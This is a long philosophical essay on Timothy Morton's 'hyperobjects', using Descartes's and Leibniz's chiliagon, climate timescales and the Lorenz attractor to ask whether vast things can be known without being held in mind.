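# Hyperobjects and the Limits of Human Cognition: Whether Vast Things Can Be Known in Part but Not Held in Mind

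## What does it mean to know something without holding it in mind?

The philosopher Timothy Morton uses the word "hyperobject" for a thing spread so widely in time and space, relative to humans, that people only ever meet pieces of it. Morton's examples include global warming, the biosphere, and all the plutonium on Earth. Morton holds that such things are real and that people can think about and compute them but cannot grasp them. Philosophers have long asked how anyone could know a thing without being able to take it in, and the distinctions that seventeenth-century writers drew are still the easiest introduction to the problem.

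### The mountain and the tree

On 27 May 1630, René Descartes wrote to Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris, to explain how he could claim to know that God is infinite and all-powerful when a finite soul cannot grasp such a being. He answered that a person can touch a mountain but cannot put their arms around it as they could a tree. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised English edition, *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he writes that "to know something you need only touch it with your thought", whereas to grasp it is to embrace it.

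A climber with a palm on the rock is touching the mountain itself, and Descartes thought that touching something in thought could likewise be enough for certainty. He told Mersenne that people know God's greatness without grasping it, much as subjects who seldom see their king can still be certain they have one.

In the same earlier letter, Descartes responds to Mersenne's point that an infinitely long line would contain infinitely many feet and infinitely many fathoms, and that, with six feet to the fathom, the first infinity would be six times the second. Descartes agreed and saw nothing absurd in this, but insisted that an infinity we could grasp would no longer be infinite. His answer about the sizes has not lasted, because Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century method, which compares infinite collections by pairing off their members, makes the feet and the fathoms equally numerous. But Cantor's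 correction is also knowledge about something nobody can survey, so it still supports the general point that we can know something about a thing without holding all of it in mind.

Descartes used a mountain, which is merely large, to defend a claim about the infinite. Human arms are too short to go around a mountain, but a big enough giant could reach around it, whereas arms of any length would fail to go around something infinite. Hyperobjects are finite, so they seem to belong with the mountain, and a mind with greater capacity might hold them easily. The philosophers in this debate disagree about whether that is right.

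### A figure with a thousand sides

Descartes's better-known example is the chiliagon, a thousand-sided figure that would fit on a sheet of paper. In the sixth of the *Meditations*, which he published in 1641, he compares it with a triangle. When he thinks of the triangle, he writes in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1996), he understands that three lines bound it and also sees those lines "with my mind's eye". He understands the chiliagon just as well, but he does not see its thousand sides in that way. He can both understand and picture a pentagon, as he goes on to say in LibreTexts' *Meditations 5 and 6*. Thinking of the chiliagon may well bring up a blurred image, but a ten-thousand-sided figure would bring up the same one, so the image does not help him tell the two apart.

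We can understand such a figure without this difficulty. In a chiliagon without dents, straight lines from one corner to every other corner not next to it cut the figure into 998 triangles, two fewer than it has sides. The angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the interior angles of the chiliagon add up to 998 × 180 = 179,640 degrees. For a figure with 999 sides, the same steps give 997 × 180 = 179,460. Anyone who follows the proof can be sure that the two totals differ by exactly 180 degrees, but the difference between the figures is hard to picture. If both are regular, with all sides and angles equal, each corner of the first measures 179.64 degrees and each corner of the second about 179.6396, whereas the corners of a square and a regular pentagon differ by 18 degrees.

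The comparison with 999 comes from John Locke, who used a solid body where Descartes had used a flat figure. In *Of Clear and Obscure, Distinct and Confused Ideas*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke asks the reader to shape one lump of gold into a body with a thousand sides and an equal lump into a body with 999. It is easy to reason about the number of sides, since a thousand divide into two equal groups and 999 do not. But Locke thinks nobody can form distinct ideas of the two bodies by shape alone, as anyone could of a cube and a five-sided body. He warns that because one familiar name covers both the clear and the confused parts of an idea, people draw conclusions from the confused part with a confidence justified only for the clear part. People could easily make the same mistake with words like "climate" and "biosphere".

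The thousand-sided chiliagon is hard to picture because it has so many sides and each makes very little difference to the outline, not because it is too big. If a regular chiliagon two metres across were drawn on a wall, each side would be about 6.3 millimetres long, and the middle of each side would lie only about five thousandths of a millimetre inside the circle that passes through the corners. Anyone standing in front of it would see a circle, so sight fails here as well as imagination. Locke found the same failure with very small things. He says that when we try to form separate ideas of the millionth part and the thousand-millionth part of the smallest speck of dust we have ever seen, we can tell them apart only by their numbers.

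Pierre Gassendi, a priest and philosopher who wrote one of the sets of objections printed with the *Meditations*, thought Descartes had made too much of the difference between picturing and understanding. In *Objections V and Replies*, Gassendi argues that a person who "understands" the chiliagon knows that the word means a figure with a thousand angles, but need not understand those angles any better than they picture them. He also denies that picturing and understanding are two kinds of mental act. In his view, as we go from triangle to quadrilateral to pentagon to hexagon and onwards, the picture gradually becomes less distinct, without any step at which we switch from one faculty to another.

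Descartes replied that people can clearly demonstrate many properties of the chiliagon, which they could not do if they perceived it confusedly or knew only the word. This seems a good answer to the charge that they know only the word, since the meaning of "chiliagon" does not include the sum of its angles, 179,640 degrees, and somebody has to work that out. Gassendi also seems right that the ability to picture a figure fades gradually, but this applies only to picturing. The proof about the angles is as clear for a thousand sides as for six. Descartes went further, however, and claimed a clear understanding "of the whole figure", even though he could not imagine all of it at once. That claim is harder to assess, because it depends on what goes through a person's mind when they reason about a thousand sides.

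### Thinking with signs

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answers this question in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, a short paper from 1684 that Bennett put into modern English in 2004. When Leibniz thinks of a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, he does not always consider what a side is, or what "equal" and "thousand" mean. He uses the words instead. Their meanings are only dimly present to him, but he remembers that he knows them and sees no need to spell them out just then. He calls this "blind or symbolic" thinking and says it occurs in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

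Leibniz's reason is that a mind can attend to only so much at once. When a notion is very complex, nobody can keep all its component notions in mind at the same time, so we use signs in their place. To the extent that someone can keep the components in mind together, Leibniz calls the knowledge "intuitive". (Kant and Bergson each use that word for something else, so "holding in mind" is a safer name.) Gassendi was therefore right that we rely heavily on words, but Descartes was also right that a person who works with the words can still understand what they are talking about. Leibniz is more cautious than Descartes and says that such a person can have understanding "of a sort".

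In blind thinking, a contradiction can go unnoticed inside a complex notion. Leibniz's example is "the fastest motion", which sounds perfectly intelligible. Suppose that a wheel turns with the fastest motion, and that we lengthen one of its spokes until it extends beyond the rim. The tip of the spoke now moves faster than a nail on the rim, so the nail was not moving with the fastest motion. Leibniz allows two ways of making sure that a notion contains no contradiction. One can analyse it completely and find none, or one can find by experience that the thing exists, since whatever exists is possible. The Earth's climate passes the second test, but this does not validate any particular theory of it, which people build in symbols and have to check by other means.

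The regular chiliagon is in one respect too easy an example, because a single short rule, a thousand equal sides meeting at equal angles, determines its whole shape. Somebody might reasonably say that anyone who thinks of the rule has thought of the whole figure, and perhaps this is what Descartes meant. But suppose that the sides and angles are all different. The interior angles still add up to 179,640 degrees, because the proof doesn't depend on the lengths of the sides, but it now takes 1,997 separate numbers to fix the figure's shape and size. A person can write these numbers down and calculate the area from them, but no one could hold them all in mind at once. A climate or a biosphere looks much more like the irregular figure than the regular one.

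### Five achievements

"Knowing" a thing, then, covers several accomplishments that need not come together. Five of them matter for what follows.

- Perceiving a thing is meeting it through the senses, as the climber meets the mountain.
- Picturing it is forming a sensory image of it, as opposed to thinking of it through words, symbols or calculation. Descartes could do this with the pentagon.
- Knowing truths about it is having well-founded beliefs about it, such as that the angles of a chiliagon add up to 179,640 degrees.
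- Calculating with it is using signs and rules to get new results, for instance that a regular chiliagon has 498,500 diagonals.
- Holding it in mind as a whole is representing its parts and their relations together, in one act of thought.

Someone can perceive a whole without noticing its parts. When yellow and blue powders are finely mixed, Leibniz says, a viewer senses both colours without noticing them and sees green. Picturing things can also be valuable even when the pictures are not true. In the modernised Early Modern Texts edition of the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, Leibniz imagines that John has looked at more pictures of plants and diagrams of machines, and read more novels, than Henry. Leibniz would say that John has more knowledge in a broad sense, even if nothing he has seen or read is true, because practice in forming images makes him better at conceiving what people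 put to him.

Knowing truths and calculating are also separable, though closely related. Someone who has read the total for the chiliagon in a reliable book knows it without being able to derive it. In the *New Essays*, Leibniz gives a subtler case, in which a person knows a parabola only as the curve that reflects parallel rays to a single point. That person knows a truth about parabolas and uses the word correctly, but may have no idea how to draw one.

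Someone who has proved a truth may still remember it after the proof has left their mind. Descartes remarks in the Fifth Meditation that he cannot keep his attention fixed on one thing, so he can remember a conclusion while no longer attending to the argument for it. He thought that only the knowledge of a God who does not deceive made it safe to go on relying on such conclusions. Gassendi objected that Euclid and Archimedes seem to have managed without thinking about God. On either view, people know many things, large and small, that they are not holding in mind, such as the theorem about the three angles of a triangle.

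### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a place over hours or days. Climate is the pattern of weather there over a long period, usually thirty years by meteorologists' convention. The pattern includes the averages, the spread around them, and how often extremes occur. Over thirty years, the daily maximum temperatures alone for a single town amount to nearly 11,000 readings.

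A tourist caught in a shower in that town perceives the weather and can picture it afterwards, but may know nothing about the climate. A climatologist on another continent has never felt rain there, but can calculate the average July temperature and the chance of frost in April, and can say whether either has shifted. An old farmer who has lived through almost all of the 11,000 days knows some truths about the climate, such as when it is usually safe to plant, but perhaps could not calculate any of the climatologist's figures. None of the three holds the whole climate in mind. The climatologist, who can do the most with it, works with signs, just as Leibniz described.

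The farmer did not perceive the climate a day at a time in the way that a hand on a rock feels part of a mountain. The rock belongs to that mountain and no other, whereas the same shower might have fallen in a wetter or drier climate. A pattern over thirty years cannot be felt on a single afternoon. The average of ten rolls of a die does not show in any one roll either, even though ten rolls take only a minute. Climate therefore escapes the senses partly because it is a pattern across many days, and only partly because it extends so far.

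Three thinkers give different accounts of such limits. Morton says that vast things escape our grasp, but also that no object of any size is ever fully accessible to anything else, which makes it unclear how much size matters. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that people know things only as they appear under the conditions of human experience, a restriction that applies to pebbles as well as galaxies. He also described a narrower failure, in which the imagination runs through the parts of something huge one after another but cannot hold them together. Henri Bergson (1859–1941) thought the difficulty was movement. The intellect, he argued, replaces a moving reality with a series of fixed positions, whether that reality is the lifting of an arm or the history of life. If we cannot hold even a figure that fits on a wall in the mind's eye, size cannot be the only obstacle. Does size alone ever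 put a thing beyond us, and if so, which of the five achievements does it prevent?

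## What is a hyperobject?

In *Hyperobjects*, Morton (2013) uses "hyperobject" for things "massively distributed in time and space relative to humans". The examples on the first page include a black hole, the Lago Agrio oil field in Ecuador, the Florida Everglades, the Solar System, all the nuclear material on Earth or just the plutonium, Styrofoam, plastic bags, and "the sum of all the whirring machinery of capitalism". Some of these are natural and others manufactured. The Everglades are a single place that a person could walk around in, while the plutonium sits in separate lots on several continents.

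The mixture makes more sense given how the idea grew. In *Timothy Morton with Greg Lindquist* (Lindquist, 2013), Morton traces it to writing *The Ecological Thought* (2010), which describes how everything is connected in a "mesh" whose members remain strange to one another. At first those members were frogs, worms, viruses and humans. Morton then realized that pollution, Styrofoam and the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic, were strange in the same way without being alive. Morton introduced the word "hyperobject" in the last section of the book. People kept inviting Morton to talk about it, and after a couple of years of lectures in Taiwan, Australia and North America, Morton wrote *Hyperobjects* in fifteen days.

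Morton (2018), in *Hyperobjects and Creativity*, also credits Björk's song "Hyperballad", whose narrator throws car parts, bottles and cutlery off a cliff and imagines her own body landing among them. The first example of a hyperobject was all the Styrofoam in the world, ever, which outlasts the people who throw it away. Within three years Morton was applying the word to planets. Morton (2013), in *Poisoned Ground*, adds tectonic plates and evolution, and says that industry produced many of these things and contemporary science made all of them discoverable. The claim about science is true of global warming, but harder to believe of the Everglades, where people lived for thousands of years before contemporary science.

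### Hyper in relation to what?

People who borrow the word often drop two qualifications that Morton makes at the start of the book. The first is that a hyperobject is "hyper" only relative to some other entity. The definition mentions humans, but Morton adds on the next page that a hyperobject is also hyper relative to worms, lemons and ultraviolet rays, and by 2018 Morton was writing "relative to the observer". *Zero Landscapes in the Time of Hyperobjects*, an earlier essay by Morton, gives the example of an apple, which would be a hyperobject to the inhabitants of a two-dimensional world because they would only ever encounter a slice of it.

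Morton's second qualification is that a hyperobject exists independently of anyone's point of view. A doorway can be too low for one person and high enough for another, but its height in centimetres is the same for both, even if nobody measures it. In the same way, a hyperobject is "not a function of our knowledge". People caused global warming by burning coal, but it would be happening even if nobody had drawn graphs of it. Morton also holds that a hyperobject is an object in its own right, not just a collection or a system of other objects. Here Morton is following object-oriented ontology, the school of the philosopher Graham Harman, which holds that an object is always more than its relations to other things.

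### Viscosity, nonlocality and interobjectivity

Morton says hyperobjects share five properties: viscosity, nonlocality, temporal undulation, phasing and interobjectivity. Morton's argument about cognition depends on temporal undulation, which concerns the timescales of hyperobjects, and phasing, which concerns the way they drop out of human view. The other three mostly describe how hyperobjects are involved with the people and things around them.

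The idea of viscosity came from oil. In Arcade's *Viscosity*, a blog post about a talk on oil that Morton was to give, Morton explains that the more someone knows about a hyperobject, the more entangled with it they realise they already are. The most everyday example in the book is a toilet. People could once suppose that whatever they flushed went "away", but now they know that it goes to a treatment plant or the Pacific Ocean. Even if engineers bury nuclear waste inside a mountain, it may leach into the groundwater, and half of any plutonium-239 in it will remain after 24,100 years.

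People are involved with a hyperobject before they learn about it, and learning about it makes them notice. Someone who reads that mercury from coal smoke collects in fish may realise that there is already some in their blood. A reviewer in Society and Space, using Jean-Paul Sartre's image of a wasp drowning in something sweet, which Morton borrows, writes that the more a person resists, the more stuck they become. In defining viscosity, Morton claims only that they find out how stuck they already were. This narrower claim fits the mercury example better, because a person who gives up tuna ends up with less mercury.

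Nonlocality means that no local manifestation of a hyperobject is directly the hyperobject. Arcade's *Nonlocality* and the book both use rain as the standard example. According to Morton, someone who feels rain on their head is in some sense experiencing global warming, but never experiences it as such. Morton also turns to *Hiroshima*, John Hersey's account of people who survived the atomic bomb. Each survivor experienced only part of the explosion, and the people nearest to it did not live to describe it. Doctor Terufumi Sasaki was carrying a blood sample along a hospital corridor, 1,650 yards from the centre, when the light of the bomb reflected in the corridor like an enormous photographic flash. The blast tore off his glasses and slippers but left him otherwise unhurt. Other witnesses, who were much further from the centre than they supposed, thought an ordinary bomb had landed close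 by.

The claim that no local event is the whole hyperobject seems right, but for different reasons in different cases. A bar of plutonium in a vault is literally a part of all the plutonium on Earth. Reactors and weapons programmes have made a few thousand tonnes of the metal, which would take up about as much room as a house. A wet afternoon is one day's contribution to the long pattern that makes up the climate. A heatwave that global warming has made hotter is an effect of that warming.

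Morton also makes a much stronger claim, that the raindrops are always a manifestation of global warming. This is true in a loose sense, since all weather now forms in an atmosphere that is warmer and can hold more moisture than it otherwise would. But this particular shower might have fallen anyway. Morton suggests that the 2011 Japanese earthquake was plausibly another manifestation, because changes in ocean temperature alter the pressure on the Earth's crust. This is a poor example, since the earthquake released strain that had built up over centuries as the Pacific plate pushed beneath Japan. If earthquakes count along with every drop of rain, we learn very little about something by calling it a manifestation of global warming.

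Interobjectivity means that a thing appears only through its effects on other things. Following Martin Heidegger, Morton observes that nobody hears the wind in itself, only the wind in the door or in the trees. Morton also gives the example of a dinosaur that steps in mud. Sixty-five million years later, a person sees a foot-shaped hole in a rock. The hole preserves the size and shape of the foot, and a row of holes preserves the stride, but none preserves the colour of the skin. Morton adds that meeting the living dinosaur would not have revealed all of it either. A fly on its eyelid gets one sample of it, its prey gets another, and even the dinosaur's own brain registers only a rough, edited version of the animal.

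Global warming leaves marks on glaciers, crops and rain gauges, but somebody has to put them together. McKenzie Wark complains in Public Seminar's *from ooo to poo* (2015) that Morton skips this work. People can comprehend the climate only because of satellites, computers, weather stations, agreed standards and international scientific labour. Morton could correctly reply that a thermometer is one more object on which the climate leaves a mark. But the idea of interobjectivity does not distinguish a sunburnt neck from a thermometer that someone has kept in the shade at a fixed height and checked against others, and only the thermometer can support a claim about a trend.

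### Do the properties pick out a class?

Jenkins (2021), in *The Weirdness of Hyperobjects*, treats the five properties as requirements for counting as a hyperobject and examines each to see whether hyperobjects are "weird" in the sense of H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. If the properties are requirements, they include things that shouldn't count as hyperobjects and exclude some of Morton's own examples.

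A black hole with ten times the mass of the Sun has a horizon about sixty kilometres across, roughly the width of London, so it is about as far from "massively distributed" as matter can get. A person who reads about a distant black hole also doesn't usually discover that they have been entangled with it all along. A single plastic bag may last for centuries but takes up hardly any space, so Morton presumably means all the bags together. A cat that crosses wet cement leaves prints just as the dinosaur did, so such traces are not unique to hyperobjects.

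Morton more or less concedes that the properties are not special to hyperobjects. In the chapter on viscosity, Morton says that in a sense all objects are caught in it, and in the chapter on interobjectivity, that nothing is ever experienced directly. On the last page of the main text, Morton writes, "In a strange way, every object is a hyperobject." The Environment & Society Portal mentions this in passing in its summary of the book, but it matters a good deal for anyone who wants to use the word to classify things. The list of properties has also changed. *Zero Landscapes* listed four "axioms", viscosity, squishing, nonlocality and transdimensionality, but not interobjectivity.

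The best defence is probably that Morton never needed the properties as a test, because the definition already determines what counts as a hyperobject. It works like the word "heavy", which comes in degrees and depends on who is lifting. On this reading, everything has the properties, but they are much harder to overlook in a climate than in a cup. Morton often argues this way, for example in saying that evolution and geological time are simply large enough to make interobjectivity visible.

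This reading makes the concept coherent, though small black holes still look like a mistaken example (the giant ones at the centres of galaxies fit better). It also weakens the link between size and elusiveness. If a cup has the same properties as a climate, then a climate's size doesn't make it elusive, but only makes its elusiveness easier to notice.

### A word from quantum physics

Physicists already used "nonlocality" for something else. They can prepare two particles together so that measurements on them agree, however far apart the particles are, in a way that would be impossible if each carried its own fixed instructions and nothing passed between them. Morton describes this as giving information to one particle and having the other respond instantly. But nobody can use this to send a message, because the results at each end look random and the agreement appears only when the experimenters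 compare their records.

Morton seems to use nonlocality as a metaphor rather than in its quantum sense. In *Zero Landscapes*, Morton takes the term from quantum theory but describes the ideas borrowed from physics as metaphors. In the book, Morton says that hyperobjects are nonlocal "but not in the quantum sense", and two pages later that the denial of locality applies to them "metaphorically". But Morton also points to quantum effects in things much larger than an electron, as if the gap in scale might be closing. One example is a metal fork 0.03 millimetres long, which Aaron O'Connell and other physicists in Santa Barbara cooled almost to absolute zero and made to vibrate and not vibrate at the same time.

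The physicists inferred this from an electrical circuit they had coupled to the device, although Morton reports that they saw it with the naked eye. The experiment also involved one object in two states at once, rather than two distant objects with matching results, and it took place near absolute zero, where weather does not occur. La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific, changes the rainfall in California by shifting the winds, and the effect takes time to arrive.

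The physics is only an analogy, then, and Morton's claim that no local manifestation is the whole hyperobject is clear and defensible without it. But the borrowed word "nonlocality" does cause confusion. Jenkins explains it as the power to influence another object at a distance, and Morton encourages this reading by writing of "action at a distance". Influence at a distance is a separate claim. Even if every influence on a storm travelled through the air from one place to the next, the storm would still not be the whole of global warming.

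### Why not just say "system"?

Scientists usually call the climate a system, so what would they gain by calling it an object? An object in Morton's sense need not be still or solid. *Zero Landscapes* describes an object as something that is distinct from us, exists whether or not we can see it, and withdraws from access. A climate scientist could accept the first two points and still call the climate a system.

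Jenkins tries to distinguish hyperobjects from systems by saying that, on some theories, all the bodies in a system exist solely to support it, whereas hyperobjects merely interact with things that may belong to systems. That account of systems would be odd if applied to the Solar System, which Morton counts as a hyperobject, because Mars does not orbit the Sun in order to support anything.

Morton makes a better case in the 2018 essay, arguing that collections are things too and that a football team is just as real as a football player. But there is more to a part than its membership in a whole. Mealworms can digest Styrofoam, so a piece of Styrofoam can stop being Styrofoam and become part of a worm. Gentle sunlight on a spring day may be partly due to global warming, but it is not only a part of global warming. A person can also be part of several hyperobjects at once.

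Thinking in this way guards against two mistakes. The first is to treat global warming as only a label for many separate weather events. *Nature is What Hurts*, a review in Electronic Book Review, highlights Morton's answer that global warming affects other objects, as objects do. The second is to treat each weather event as nothing but global warming, which Morton comes close to doing in a remark about raindrops in the earlier book.

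Calling global warming an object does not explain how its parts act on one another. For example, warmer air can hold more water vapour, which traps heat, so warming causes further warming. A description of the climate as a system includes this loop, which helps scientists work out how much warming to expect.

The plutonium raises the opposite difficulty, because it is hardly a system. Plutonium in a French store does not affect plutonium in an American warhead. In 2013 Morton denied that hyperobjects are just collections, but in 2018 called them "vast heaps of things". If any heap counts as an object, so do all the left shoes in Europe. Some philosophers accept this because they hold that any things whatever compose a further thing, but on their view being an object does not distinguish the plutonium from any other collection. Withdrawal is then the only thing that "object" adds to "system",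 and Morton attributes withdrawal to paper cups as well as planets.

### From object to threat

The best-developed adaptation of the idea is Elizabeth Boulton's "hyperthreat". In *Theoretical Background*, an appendix published by Marine Corps University Press, she keeps Morton's five properties but replaces "object" with "threat" to bring out the harm involved, including harm to animals and plants. The term covers environmental destruction generally as well as global warming.

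Boulton thinks that Morton portrays people as having lost all agency. She replies that people can still affect how severe the damage will be, drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz and studies of how societies mobilise against overwhelming enemies. Morton's 2013 book has plenty about human weakness and "lameness" for her to object to. But the two are closer than this suggests, since Morton writes in the 2018 essay that hyperobjects, though huge, can "be defeated and dismantled".

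Boulton and Morton disagree more deeply about blame. Boulton says that Morton's concept does not deal with culpability. Researchers on disasters and security used to separate hazards, such as an ordinary cyclone, from threats, which involve a decision to do harm. Boulton argues that this division needs review. The people who contribute to the hyperthreat range from unwitting participants in a fossil-fuel economy to those who spread disinformation on purpose. The victims, many of them other species or people not yet born, are mostly far from the people who make the decisions.

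That is a real gap, and officers who plan against threats may find "hyperthreat" easier to work with. But Boulton also writes of a "brain" behind the hyperthreat and of its hostile intent. Because a lobbyist has intentions and a heatwave doesn't, a planner who treats both as one enemy will find it harder to decide what to do about either. She also describes hyperobjects as partly conceptual, because the idea of them has its own effects, whereas Morton insists that they are real whether or not anyone thinks of them. Ideas do have effects. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which Boulton lists among Morton's examples, fear of infection could empty a street that the virus had not yet reached.

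## Why does Morton say a hyperobject can be thought and computed but not grasped?

Readers of *Hyperobjects* disagree about how much Morton thinks people can know. Davies, in *The uncanniness of climate*, takes Morton to mean that we can learn about hyperobjects through experience but cannot grasp them "cognitively or theoretically". Bart Welling, in a review of Morton for the journal The Goose, describes hyperobjects as too massive and long-lived for our minds to comprehend. But the magazine Kinfolk suggests that we can comprehend global warming without taking in all the ways it will appear. Each of these readings has some basis in the book, because Morton makes three claims of different strengths and doesn't separate them.

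### What Morton claims

The weakest claim, which Morton makes in the caption to a graph of rising temperatures, is that global warming "cannot be directly seen, but it can be thought and computed". On this view, we can't perceive global warming as a whole, but we can still know truths about it and calculate with it, and the graph is an example of both.

Later in the book, Morton says that hyperobjects extend so far in time that they become "almost impossible to hold in mind". This is a claim about human attention and memory. The word "almost" suggests that the difficulty is a matter of degree, so a mind with more attention and memory might do better. Leibniz would have agreed, and would have said the same about a thousand-sided figure.

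Morton's strongest claim is that some beings are "not purely thinkable", because a thought about a thing is never that thing. On one reading, this is obvious, since a thought about a brick is not a brick. On a bolder reading, there is something about the brick that no thought could get right.

None of these claims follows from the others. Anyone can think about the number seven, though nobody has seen it. A person can see all of an irregular thousand-sided figure at once on a sheet of paper but can't hold its measurements in mind. A four-note tune is easy to hear and remember, yet Morton would say that even the tune is not purely thinkable.

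Kinfolk's version fits the caption, and Welling's is close to the remark about holding things in mind. Davies's is too strong to fit either, because working out a temperature trend is clearly theoretical knowledge. Morton could support Davies's version only with the bolder reading of "not purely thinkable." Morton has four main arguments that hyperobjects can't be grasped, and they support different claims.

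### A hundred thousand years

The argument from time begins with the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil. Morton writes that 75 per cent of global warming's effects will remain in 500 years, 25 per cent of the carbon compounds will still be in the air after 30,000 years, and 7 per cent of the effects will remain after 100,000 years. Morton calls these timescales the horrifying, the terrifying and the petrifying.

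The figures come from the climate scientist David Archer, but Morton seems to have confused two of them. In *How long will global warming last?*, an online article that Morton cites, Archer (2005) explains that about three quarters of the carbon dioxide dissolves in the ocean, mostly within several hundred years. Reactions with calcium carbonate and igneous rock remove the rest much more slowly, and about 7 per cent is still in the air after 100,000 years. So most of the gas has left the air after five hundred years. Morton's sentence could just about mean that three quarters of the effects will be over by then, but most readers will take it to mean that three quarters will remain.

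The 30,000 years is Archer's estimate of the gas's average lifetime, and Archer warns that it is deceptive because a small, very long-lived remainder raises the average. If three quarters of the gas lasted 300 years on average, the other quarter would have to last about 119,000 years on average to bring the overall figure to 30,000. Archer does not say in the article that a quarter of the gas remains after 30,000 years, and later work suggests that a quarter is too high. Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, compared several models of the carbon cycle. In all of them, 20 to 35 per cent of the gas remains once the air and the ocean have come into balance, which takes between 200 and 2,000 years. Calcium carbonate then removes more over another 3,000 to 7,000 years.

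Morton also switches between carbon and its effects, which decline at different rates. Warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so each extra tonne of gas has a little less effect than the one before. Suppose emissions double the carbon dioxide in the air. When a quarter of the extra gas is left, the concentration is 1.25 times its original level, and the warming influence is log 1.25 divided by log 2, or about 32 per cent of its peak. The warming therefore outlasts the gas somewhat, as Archer and colleagues point out, but not by enough for 75 per cent of the warming to remain after five centuries.

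Morton argues that "very large finitude" is harder to deal with than infinity, and a long tail of any size would support this, whatever the exact percentages. "I can think infinity," Morton writes, "But I can't count up to one hundred thousand." This isn't literally true, since counting to 100,000 at two seconds a number would take about 56 hours, or a week of eight-hour days. But a bag of rice weighing a couple of kilograms holds about that many grains, and nobody who looks at it pictures 100,000 separate grains.

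The comparison with infinity is also unfair. Infinity seems easier to think of than 100,000 only because Morton compares the idea of infinity with an image of 100,000 things. We think of infinity through a rule, such as that every whole number has another one after it. But 100,000 has an equally short rule, which is to multiply five tens together. We can easily think of both using signs, but we can't picture every member of either.

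Morton makes a better point in the same passage, though it isn't about cognition. Morton says that "forever" makes people feel important, whereas thinking about 100,000 years makes them face something they have helped to cause. A Styrofoam cup will last more than four centuries longer than its user. Nobody alive in 100,000 years will be related to Morton in any meaningful way, yet what Morton does now will affect them. That thought may well be harder to live with than the thought of eternity, even if it's no harder to understand.

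Edwards (2024), in *From Speculative Realism to an Aesthetics of Scale*, a doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, discusses people who have to plan for such periods. Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel in the granite of Finland, must stay secure for longer than any human structure has lasted. Its planners have had to consider how to warn future visitors away without knowing what language they will speak. A far larger memory would not help the planners, because what they lack is evidence about future languages. Edwards finds the problem humbling but insists that it is quite different from thinking about the infinite.

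Nobody can perceive all of a 100,000-year period, because nobody lives that long. A creature that lived for a million years could, so this limit depends on how long the period is relative to a human life.

Morton adds an argument from Einstein's theories of relativity, under which clocks at different heights or speeds run at different rates. A clock in an aeroplane at 39,000 feet runs faster than one on the ground because gravity is weaker there. It gains about 47 billionths of a second over a ten-hour flight, ignoring a smaller opposite effect from the plane's speed. Morton says that such effects also occur along a pencil, and that we take the pencil for a rigid body only because of "a false immediacy". Welling replies that leopards and quantum theorists both depend on their everyday experience of solid things, which is normally good enough.

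Physicists can calculate the discrepancy between the clocks, so it is hardly an example of something beyond our grasp. Relativity does set one strict limit on what we can observe, because no signal travels faster than light. Nobody on Earth can yet have seen what happened on the Sun in the last eight minutes. A much more intelligent observer would face the same limit, which depends on how far away a thing is, not how large it is.

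### The apple and the attractor

Morton's second argument, called "phasing", is that hyperobjects occupy more dimensions than we can see. When an apple passes through a flat world, the inhabitants see some dots where its base first touches, then a round patch that grows and shrinks, then perhaps a single point, and then nothing. Morton thinks people encounter global warming in much the same way. They see hurricanes and droughts appear and disappear, but global warming is there all along.

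The flat people would never see or picture an apple, but they could know a good deal about one. If the apple is a ball with a radius of 4 centimetres, a slice 2 centimetres from its centre is a circle with a radius of √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 centimetres. If the apple also moves at a steady speed, a flat mathematician who timed the patch as it grew and shrank could discover that its changing radius fits this formula, and could then work out the ball's volume. Hospital scanners also record a body in slices, which a computer puts together.

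The apple has one more dimension of ordinary space than the flat world. But when Morton applies the example to the climate, the extra dimensions belong to a "phase space", an abstract space in which each point stands for one complete state of a system. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of its angle and its speed, so its phase space has two dimensions. Two pendulums have a four-dimensional phase space, which nobody can picture. Yet anyone can watch both pendulums swing, so a thing can be in full view even when nobody can picture its phase space.

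The number of dimensions also has little to do with size. If we treat the Sun and the eight planets as points, each needs three numbers for position and three for velocity, or 54 in all. A cup of tea contains about 8 × 10²⁴ water molecules, and describing them the same way takes about 5 × 10²⁵ numbers. The tea has far more dimensions than the Solar System because we chose to describe it in more detail.

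Morton's main illustration is the Lorenz attractor, a shape like a folded figure eight. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below. Only three numbers describe its state. The first, x, is how fast the fluid turns over; y is the difference in temperature between the rising and sinking fluid; and z is how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. With the values that Lorenz chose, three equations give the rate at which each number changes over time:

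- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Anyone can start with almost any three numbers, calculate how fast each is changing, move forward a tiny step, and repeat. The results trace a path through three-dimensional space. The path loops around a point where x and y are both about 8.5 and z is 27, then crosses over and loops around another where x and y are both about −8.5. It keeps switching between them irregularly, never settling down or repeating itself. The two sets of loops are the two halves of the figure eight.

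Lorenz produced the shape from these three equations and needed no weather records, although Morton says it appears when one plots "the sum of weather events" in phase space. It is also an odd example of something too high-dimensional to see, since it has three dimensions and Morton's book includes a drawing of it. Morton admits to being able to picture it "somewhat roughly".

The attractor illustrates a different limit, on long-range prediction. If two paths start a millionth of a unit apart, the gap between them grows about two and a half times in each unit of the model's time. After some 15 units, or around twenty loops, the gap is about a million times larger, and the first path no longer helps predict the second. The system has only three variables, but someone who can see the attractor's whole shape still cannot say which half the path will be in after fifty loops, because nobody can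 measure the starting point precisely enough. Yet the overall shape stays the same from one run to the next, just as a climate can be predictable when the weather on a particular day next year is not.

A description of the climate can have millions of variables. If we divide the Earth's surface into squares 100 kilometres across, we get about 51,000 of them, and we can divide the air above each into 50 layers. If each of the resulting boxes needs a temperature, a pressure, a humidity and two numbers for the wind, it takes nearly 13 million numbers to describe the atmosphere at one moment. Nobody can hold these numbers in mind or draw the phase space they belong to, but we already could not picture the four-dimensional space of the two pendulums. The millions of extra variables therefore do not make the climate's phase space any less picturable, though they do make the climate much harder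 to compute and impossible to survey.

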